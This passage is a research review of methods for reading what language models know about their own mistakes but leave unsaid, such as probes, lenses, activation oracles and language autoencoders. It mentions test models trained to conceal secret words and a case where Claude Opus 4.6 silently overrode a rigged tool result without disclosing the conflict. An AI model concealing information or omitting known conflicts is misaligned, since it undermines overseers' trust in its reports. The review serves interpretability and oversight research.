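Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict how its answers would vary. The probes were good at identifying questions that drew many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90). They were much worse at identifying questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67), and these repeated mistakes are the ones that a self-critique most needs to catch.

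The probes did not transfer well either. A probe trained on one set of questions and tested on another usually did better than chance, but seldom better than a token score, which needs no probe. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a model had recognised a bug in its program.

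### Choosing among thirty answers

In a stricter test, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose one of the 30 sampled answers to each question. The test is stricter because detecting hard questions doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. They compared the chosen answer with the model's usual answer, produced by always writing the most probable next token, and with the answer that came up most often.

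For the instruction-following Mistral, the usual answer was right on 63% of trivia questions, the most common answer on 67% and the probe's choice on 71%. On mathematics, the figures were 55%, 57% and 70%. The gains were largest on questions the model nearly always got wrong but occasionally got right. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer. On trivia questions of this kind, the usual answer was right 11% of the time and the probe's choice 53%.

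Mistral's hidden states therefore contained information that favoured Blaenavon, even though the model rarely gave that answer. The probe again didn't help the base version of Mistral on trivia, where the probe's choices were right 62% of the time and the usual answers 63%.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal definition. They start with a factual question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible incorrect ones. A scoring function is any rule that uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that function, is:

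K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

A tie does not count as a success. K is calculated in nearly the same way as an AUROC, but for one question at a time. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the researchers used one wording to save computation.

An external score may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. P(True) is an example, and so is the probability that the model would write the answer. An internal score may also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score:

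average K of the internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

The margin Δ rules out differences that could easily be due to chance. Gekhman and colleagues set it with a test of statistical significance.

### Working out K for one question

Gekhman and colleagues give a real example in which they ask the model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows two correct answers and three of the paper's four incorrect ones. It omits the fourth, the carmaker Stellantis, to keep the arithmetic short.

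| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs.

- **Probability of writing the answer:** "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" and "BMW engines". "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of all and beats nothing. K is 2/6, or about 0.33.
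- **P(True):** "Volvo Buses" beats "BMW" and "BMW engines" but only ties with "BMW Group". "Volvo" beats "BMW engines". K is 3/6, or 0.5.
- **Probe:** both correct answers beat all three incorrect ones. K is 6/6, or 1.

Gemma would write "BMW" about three times in four. When asked whether that answer is correct, it gives "correct" a probability of 94.1%, while the probe gives "BMW" only a 2.4% chance of being right. A critique that agreed with Gemma's stated judgement would contain no objection.

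However, a perfect K doesn't mean the probe can identify wrong answers. All five of its scores are below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the two correct answers as well. The probe shows that Gemma's hidden states favour "Volvo" over "BMW". A self-critique involves a different task, which is recognising "BMW" as a mistake without seeing the alternatives.

### How much knowledge was hidden

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about four relations: a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer and a musician's record label. For every question, they collected the model's usual answer and sampled 1,000 more. For 64% of questions, the model had not produced the correct answer, so they added it from their dataset. Another language model labelled the answers as correct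 or incorrect, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its labels by hand.

Gekhman and colleagues tried to keep the probe from simply learning to detect familiar questions. In an ordinary training set, most right answers come from questions the model knows, and most wrong answers come from questions it doesn't. So they trained the probe on questions the model usually answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question, which they got by making the model's sampling more random. They also removed overlaps between training and test questions. For example, someone who was the subject of a training question about marriage could not be the answer to a test question about marriage.

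The probe had a higher average K than every external score tested, for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to an increase from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them. Llama's gap was small mainly because P(True) worked well for that model. The gap therefore depends on how well a model answers questions about its answers, as well as on what its hidden states contain.

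In the most extreme cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues say in their introduction that this happened on 9% of questions. When they counted only the cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

Exploiting these gaps improved accuracy modestly. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and using the probe to choose from the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, improved by only one percentage point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. One reason is that the probe could not choose a correct answer the model had never written. When the researchers made sure the correct answer was among the options, average accuracy rose to 32.0%.

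### Probing a model while it reasons

The models in these two studies gave short answers. Reasoning models write long working first, and often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used probes to test whether the hidden states show which of these intermediate answers are correct.

The researchers tested six open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They split each model's working wherever words such as "wait" and "alternatively" suggested a new line of thought. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the intermediate answer in each part and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each part. The probe could be slightly more complex than a linear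 one, but in many cases a linear probe was enough.

Such a probe gives more detail than a single score for the whole response because it indicates which intermediate answers are probably wrong, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 for every probe tested on the kind of problem it was trained on, although their results include one of 0.67, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on logic puzzles. The probe for the same model reached 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on AIME, a harder competition, but that test included only 25 problems. The probes' probabilities were mostly well calibrated, with an average error below 0.10 in most cases and 0.14 in the worst.

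The probes again transferred best between similar tasks. For the Llama model, a probe trained on MATH reached 0.83 on school mathematics but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. The probe still ranked AIME answers fairly well (AUROC 0.76), but its probabilities for those answers were off by 0.28 on average.

Training a model to reason seems to strengthen the signal. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no such training, did much worse than one on a reasoning model built from the same base model. The two kinds of model also produce very different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

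To test whether the model used this information, the researchers stopped its reasoning once the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being right. With a threshold of 0.90, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% while it wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, its accuracy was 88.2% and it wrote 24% fewer tokens. The model had often kept checking answers that its hidden states already indicated were right.

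This is good evidence that reasoning models don't fully use the information in their hidden states. But the evidence is about models checking correct answers unnecessarily, not about the critique gap, where models fail to report wrong answers. The experiment compared the probe with the point where the model stopped writing, and did not examine what the model wrote about its answers.

### What a written critique might add

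The external scores in these studies are probabilities, which are a poor substitute for critiques. In a critique, the model can write several sentences, compare alternatives and revise its judgement. When Gekhman and colleagues measured P(True), they had the model choose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect without reasoning first. They also tried prompting it to give its confidence as a number, but dropped this method because it performed poorly.

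The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tested only three external scores. If the model first wrote out its reasons and then gave a verdict, the probability of that verdict would be another. In the Volvo example, the model might have mentioned in a few sentences of reasoning that B58 is the name of both a bus and an engine. If that led it to prefer the correct answers, its knowledge would no longer count as hidden.

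Critiques could also do worse than P(True). Saunders and colleagues found that their model's critiques of summaries were a less reliable guide to quality than its yes-or-no judgements. So these studies don't show whether a probe's lead over a written critique would be larger or smaller than its lead over P(True).

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares models' hidden states with their stated confidence, though not with full critiques. A probe of the hidden states separated right from wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, while stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right reasoning and 4.55 for wrong reasoning. But when the probe was used to choose among several attempts at the same problem, it did no better than random choice and worse than taking the most common answer. A perfect choice among 12 attempts would have been right 88–91%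 of the time. A probe that mainly detected which problems were hard could have a high AUROC and still fail in this way.

The researchers also asked the model to revise its answer whenever the probe flagged an error. This lowered accuracy by 3%, and even a perfect probe would have raised it by only 1%. The model may have needed a description of the error, which a probe's score cannot provide.

Reasoning does not always help a model act on the information in its hidden states. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied five models as they reasoned from text in which the researchers had planted errors without warning them. A probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, while the models' stated confidence was at best a rough indicator. When the models reasoned step by step, the probe did just as well, but the models' accuracy on the problems with planted errors fell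 to 1.2%. However, a model solving a problem may simply build on the text it is given, so asking it to look for errors in that text would be a fairer test of its critiques.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes almost the opposite behaviour. Reasoning models sometimes recovered from planted mistakes and reached the right answer without writing that they had found an error. The researchers identified a pattern in the hidden states that accompanied these silent recoveries, and strengthening or weakening it changed how well the models detected errors. This comes closer to showing that a model can detect a flaw and not mention it. But the models were working on problems when they left the mistakes unmentioned, and they might still have reported them in a critique.

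## Translating hidden states into words

A probe outputs only a number, so it can't describe a flaw the way a critique can. To train a probe for a particular bug, such as the wrong divisor in the exam-score program, someone would have to think of the bug beforehand. If researchers could turn a model's hidden states into words, they could more easily find out what the model recognised but didn't mention.

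Researchers can translate a hidden state into words by using the model's own output step to produce a ranked list of words, or by training a second model to describe the state.

### Reading a state through the model's vocabulary

To choose its next token, a model multiplies its final hidden state by a fixed grid of numbers called the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the model had to stop there and write. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

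token probabilities = softmax(W h)

Here h is the hidden state, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training. It works fairly well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model represents information in a different format from the one W decodes.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this difference. They measured how small changes to a hidden state alter the model's final-layer states, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gave them a matrix J for each layer:

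token probabilities = softmax(W J h)

This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The averaging picks out words that a hidden state tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not the model says them in the current one.

For example, the researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens produced "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check whether the model was using this information, they replaced the "spider" part of the hidden states with the corresponding part for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On a set of 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials.

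### What a model is able to report

Gurnee and colleagues call a representation verbalisable if it is ready for the model to put into words if the occasion arises. They find these representations using the J-lens, which links each token in the vocabulary to a direction in the space of hidden states. The verbalisable part of a hidden state is the part they can build by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space.

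To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space, they extracted Sonnet 4.5's representations of various concepts and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in each representation's values. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped its choice for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder at the same strength. Even that small effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

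So a model may be unable to directly report most of what its hidden states contain, but it can still use that information. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when the researchers had inserted a sentence in French.

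Noticing the odd sentence is a little like judging that an answer has a flaw. The model gave a correct yes-or-no answer without relying on the representation it would have used to name the passage's language. This fits the possibility, raised by Saunders and colleagues, that a model can judge a summary to be poor without being able to explain why. However, the experiment used only eight passages and did not include a critique task.

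Information outside the J-space can still enter it later. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Similarly, a model might leave out the wrong divisor when asked for general criticism but report it when asked about the divisor. In that case, the model would have been able to report the flaw all along, but the general request would not have prompted it to retrieve the information.

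The J-lens can also miss things that a model could say, because it covers only concepts with a single-token name, which excludes phrases such as "divides by the wrong number". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to phrases by scoring a set of candidates against the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues themselves regard the J-lens as an incomplete picture of what a model can report.

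### Asking a second model about the state

A decoder, a second language model that takes hidden states as input, can give fuller answers than a list of tokens. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, a method for training such a decoder. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they gave the target model prompts designed to produce a known attribute and recorded its hidden states. A commercial language model wrote the prompts, along with questions and answers about the attribute. They then trained the decoder to answer the questions from the hidden states.

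LatentQA now matters mainly for the methods that followed it. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle receives a written question along with a placeholder for each hidden state. After the oracle's second layer, they add the target's hidden state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder:

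h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here, ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The formula rescales v to this length so that hidden states from different layers have a similar strength.

The training set contained about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about the instructions given to a model, and others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the hidden states. This task needs no labels, so researchers can create as many examples as they like.

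To check the oracles' answers, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the models' internals, a method based on the logit lens. On models that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

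The oracle recovered some hidden information but missed the secret word about four times in five. Its accuracy could improve if it read a single token instead of the whole prompt. In any case, if an oracle didn't mention a flaw, that would be weak evidence that the target had not recognised it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that may fail to name particular concepts even when the hidden state contains them.

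Asking an oracle about the divisor would also give it the same hint that the teacher's question gave the original model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple changes of wording shifted the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also invented confident explanations based on cues in the question.

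### Getting a description without a question

The natural language autoencoder, which is the main subject of that paper, removes the question. It consists of two models. One reads a hidden state and writes a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. The researchers first trained both on summaries of text to keep the descriptions readable, then rewarded the first model for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

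FVE = 1 − reconstruction error / variance of the hidden states

The decoders reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average hidden state every time and 1 is perfect.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar decoder, by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

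Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their decoder's output contained many false statements about the text the target model had read. Statements about general themes were right more often than those about specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. The lower accuracy on details is a problem for detecting unreported flaws such as a wrong divisor. Researchers also have no way to check statements about what the model noticed as they can check statements about the text, by comparing them with the text itself.

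However, researchers can test whether editing a description changes what the model does. In one case, the decoder's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

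### When the decoder supplies the answer itself

The main danger is that a decoder may report what is plausible from the context instead of what the target has represented. Given hidden states from the exam-score program, the decoder might reconstruct the code, find the divisor bug itself and attribute the finding to the target. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion.

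Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used several controls to test whether decoders read the target model's own knowledge. They first gave a Llama model the original text and question but no hidden states. It averaged 64% accuracy over six sets of factual questions, the same as a decoder trained with LatentQA. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's on most of the question sets. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a decoder can read the target's own knowledge.

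For a stricter test, the researchers trained the target on biographies of fictional people. In one version, each person's details matched what their name suggested. In another, they shuffled the details, and in a third, they made up both the names and the details. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

| Biographies | Text only | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Details match the names | 36% | 72% |
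| Details shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Names and details made up | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when the country could be inferred from the name. Li and colleagues then reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the decoder instead of the target. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been right by chance, but none can have drawn on knowledge from the target.

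Newer decoders have passed tests that text inversion would fail. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can recover biographical facts that a model learned in fine-tuning and that don't appear in the input. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the same text went through three versions of a model, each trained to hide a different word, and the decoder gave a different answer for each version. The differences must have come from the models, since the text didn't change.

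*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the model Qwen3-8B could identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of an essay's author. Under almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few hidden states than when it read the text itself.

These results show that decoders can extract information that isn't obvious from the text, but they don't show that any particular answer is faithful. Oracles also tend to answer whether or not there are good grounds for the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes an earlier admission that an oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

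### Tests on flaws missing from a self-critique

A brief search found no study that tested these tools on flaws missing from a self-critique, but Gurnee and colleagues report a few related cases. In one, the J-lens indicated that Sonnet 4.5 had noticed a bug in code it was reading. In another experiment, they made the model begin its reply by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then ranked highly in the J-lens, yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. This looks like an unspoken objection, but it concerned a preference, not a mistake. When they made the model begin with a factual error or a choice that was clearly wrong for the person described, it defended the statement only 3% of the time.

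Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. At the token where it gave the answer, the decoder's descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect. A separate analysis confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, which supports the view that it relied on its own answer. The analysis is weaker evidence that the model had noticed the conflict and left it out, and nobody asked the model to critique its reply.

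A direct test would be to have a model critique its own flawed answers and record its hidden states as it does so. Researchers would then check whether a decoder can identify, from those states, the flaws that the critique left out, and whether it wrongly reports them for matched answers without those flaws. The decoder might find flaws itself instead of reading them from the model's hidden states. To rule this out, the researchers would compare the decoder's output with that of a model given only the text, and with the decoder's output when the same text is run through a version of the original model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

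## What an internal error signal proves

Suppose a probe reads the hidden states behind the exam-score program and gives the program a high probability of being wrong. This result could support three different claims:

- The hidden states contain information about the error.
- The model uses that information, so changing it would change what the model writes or does.
- The model could report the error if someone asked in the right way.

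A successful probe is direct evidence only that the model contains information about its errors. Even that needs checking, because a probe can score well without detecting any error.

### Containing, using and reporting

Agolli draws much the same distinction and applies it to an AI agent that looks for security holes. The agent concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit a function in a software library. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, but doesn't point to any mistake. The warning is wrong in this case. The agent accepts it when assessing its own reasoning, but keeps its conclusion anyway. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

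Agolli supposes that the agent has an internal signal that is usually present when its reasoning is sound, though the agent might simply be stubborn. The signal determines which conclusions the agent keeps, but the agent can't use it when assessing itself. In a made-up example, 1,000 conclusions have all drawn a warning, and 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. The signal is present for 95 of these and for 45 of the other 900. An agent that follows the signal keeps 140 conclusions, of which 68% are sound, compared with 10% of the full set. If the agent assessed itself using only the evaluator's record, it would reject all 140.

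A probe could show that this agent contains the signal. To show that the agent uses it, researchers would have to change the signal, leave the warning alone, and see whether the agent drops its conclusion. If the self-assessment stayed the same, that would suggest the signal was not available to the self-assessment. They would also run the reverse test by changing the evaluator's record and leaving the signal alone, which should change the self-assessment but not the conclusion. Agolli calls this pattern a double dissociation.

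The critique gap would be the reverse of this case, with an internal signal that indicates a flaw while the model approves the work in its self-assessment. Agolli acknowledges that existing findings don't show that any current system has the required structure. A 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues, which Agolli cites, provides some evidence that models use internal confidence. The probability a model gave its answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice. But this confidence is about whether an answer is correct, and faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer. For example, the exam-score program returns the right average if every pupil scored zero.

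### What else a probe may have learned

Several other explanations can account for a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones, and each calls for its own control.

| What the probe may have learned | Control |
|---|---|
| Which problems are hard | Compare right and wrong answers to the same problem |
| The length or wording of the text | Train a classifier on the text alone |
| An arbitrary pattern in the labels | Train the same kind of probe on random labels |
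| The marks of one kind of planted error | Test on a kind of error left out of training |

Problem difficulty is a serious concern because models represent it before they start to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states recorded after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right, and those trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions. Like the probe that Orgad and colleagues read at the end of the question, they can't have detected a mistake, because the model hadn't answered yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that such early hidden states contain information about both how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it.

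An invented example shows how well a probe could do on difficulty alone. Half the problems are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 10% right. The probe detects only whether a problem is hard. A random wrong answer comes from a hard problem 90% of the time, and a random right answer comes from an easy problem 90% of the time. The probe therefore ranks the two correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It gives them the same score with probability 0.18, and a tie counts as half:

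AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90

Yet this probe would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem.

Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by sampling several answers to each problem, calculating the AUROC separately for each problem that has both right and wrong answers, and averaging the results. In the invented example, this gives 0.5. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses this measure, and also subtracts each problem's average hidden state before fitting the probe. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reviews recent reports that hidden states predict the outcome of a model's reasoning, and finds that few of them control for difficulty at all.

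Hidden states contain information about the words a model has read and written, so a probe may also succeed because wrong answers tend to be longer or to use certain phrases. A simple control is a classifier given only which words appear and how often. The classifier should be about as simple as the probe, because a powerful language model might detect the error from the text.

In one comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for both text and difficulty. In one analysis, a probe of hidden states predicted correctness better than a word-based classifier across all questions. Among answers to the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the classifier 0.611, a difference that could be due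 to chance.

### Random labels and mistaken ones

A flexible probe can also learn a task from its training labels without much help from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with an older language model called ELMo. Their probes identified the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. They then calculated:

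selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the complex one could have reached its score largely by memorising.

Researchers have to adapt the control to the pattern a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning would work when transplanted. Early states worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs were still higher than the control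 probes', by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

Control tasks are not foolproof. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that learned random part-of-speech labels with 74% accuracy. By that measure, it was the least selective method in the study, but the researchers' other tests suggested that it was the most selective. They questioned the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states can't contain information that helps with random labels.

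The real labels can also be wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the stored labels marked some correct answers as mistakes because the model had written "true" where the answer key had "yes". They also marked an answer as a mistake when the grading program couldn't read it. A probe trained on such labels may learn to detect unusual formatting.

### Searching for truth without labels

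Even accurate labels record only which answers are right, not which ones the model recognises as right. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined way to label what the model recognises. One response is to do without labels.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search. They took a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and completed it once with "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe gave each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Burns and colleagues fitted the probe by making the following quantity as small as possible across many questions:

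loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The researchers first subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from the hidden state of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", to keep the probe from simply detecting the last word.

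Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they didn't favour either option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore seemed able to recover right answers from a model's internal state even when the model's output was false.

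Farquhar and colleagues showed that features other than knowledge can also minimise the loss. Suppose a random half of the questions end in "Banana" and the rest in "Shed". A probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question. Its loss would be zero, although it had learned nothing about the answers. The same construction works for any feature that divides the questions into two groups.

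The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also tested which ones the method finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead stated what a character named Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version with a different task, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the probes predicted her answers on those questions.

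Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the Alice experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched a word earlier in the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. Either explanation would be a problem for research on self-critique. If the user or the model has written that the exam-score program looks fine, a probe could pick up that stated opinion and miss the model's own assessment of the divisor.

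### A strong signal on one model

Yuan and colleagues, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems from the model's hidden state at the end of each solution. They trained it on labelled solutions to 100 problems. On 200 other problems, with the model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe did much better than every alternative they tried.

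| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.72 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.72 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.67 |

The probe's AUROC varied widely between models. In five-fold cross-validation on the training problems, it ranged across nine models from 0.67 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter one. For the five models also tested on separate problems, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. Another table gives Qwen2.5-3B an AUROC of only 0.80 at the end of the solution, on a sample of 89, and the paper does not explain the difference.

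Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. For the four models in their table, wrong solutions received error scores that were 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to AUROCs of only about 0.54 to 0.69. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference of 0.55 standard deviations corresponds to about 0.65, far below 0.95. In a separate test on a reasoning model, right solutions received the higher error scores on average, but with 14 problems the difference was not statistically significant. Difficulty therefore probably explains much of the headline figure, although some signal seems to remain.

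The text control has a similar weakness. A probe on the hidden state after the first step of a solution had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier on that step's text. But the hidden state also contains information about the problem, which the text of that step may not reveal. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that the first-step result has no control for difficulty. On whole solutions the probe scored 0.95, but Yuan and colleagues do not report a text classifier for comparison.

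Yuan and colleagues describe the models as concealing what they know, partly because, for 65% of wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 out of 5 and the probe's score for error was above 0.5. Since average confidence in wrong solutions was 4.55, most of them probably met the confidence condition. The 65% may therefore mainly reflect how often the probe flagged wrong solutions, and Yuan and colleagues give no matching figure for correct solutions. The models also rated their confidence and did not write critiques, so the figure can't show that they would have left the errors out of a critique.

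### Attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of changing or acting on the error signal to improve the model's answers, with little success. These attempts might have worked better if the probe had found information that the model could use to correct itself.

The first was steering, which reduced the part of the hidden state that pointed in the probe's error direction while the model was writing. The best result was a gain of four percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by six.

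Using the probe to select among sampled solutions also helped little. With 12 solutions per problem, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice (70% compared with 72%), and the most common answer was right 75% of the time. Asking the model to try again, as described earlier, slightly lowered accuracy.

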